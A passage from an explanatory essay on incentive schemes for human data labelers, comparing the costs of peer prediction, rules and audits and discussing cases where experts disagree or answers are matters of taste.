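| Peer prediction | $1.25, or nothing if the company already collects two labels per item | Any shortcut that several labelers share |
| Detailed rules that take 15% longer | $0.19, plus writing the rules | Anyone who ignores them |
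| Audit of 400 items a quarter, 15 minutes each | $0.15 on 40,000 labels | Errors the auditor shares |

Repeating items is the cheapest method and gives the company the least information. The audit costs $6,000 a quarter regardless of volume, which would be expensive for a small project. Such a project could audit a smaller sample, but it would then detect only large changes. The penalties and bonuses add their own cost. In the first example, replacing the $13.33 penalty with a $13.33 bonus for each check passed would add about 63 cents to the cost of every careful label.

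### When even experts do not know

These calculations all require h to be larger than g. If experts split evenly on whether a piece of tax advice is sound, a careful answer is no more likely than a guess to match the expert's. Then h − g is zero, and no penalty or rate of checking makes careful work pay. The proposal by Gao and colleagues also fails in this case, because it relies on trusted graders whose judgements are noisy but informative.

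Sometimes the answer becomes known only later, such as when a court settles a tax question or a forecast comes true. The company can then pay labelers a bonus on those items. However, labelers may value a payment less when it is that far off, and the items that get resolved may not resemble the rest.

Questions of taste have no correct answer to check labels against. One approach, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for her own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and bases her pay on both. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, the original version guarantees honest answers only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit, a condition no labeling budget can meet. A later version works with small groups, but it lets people earn the maximum by all giving the same answer without considering the question.

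When even an expert can't tell a thoughtful answer from a lucky guess, the remaining option is close to the fixed fee that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when nobody can measure the important part of a job. The company pays by the hour, allows enough time, and chooses people who already care about the subject. It can repeat a few items to detect anyone clicking at random, but otherwise it has to trust labelers to be careful.
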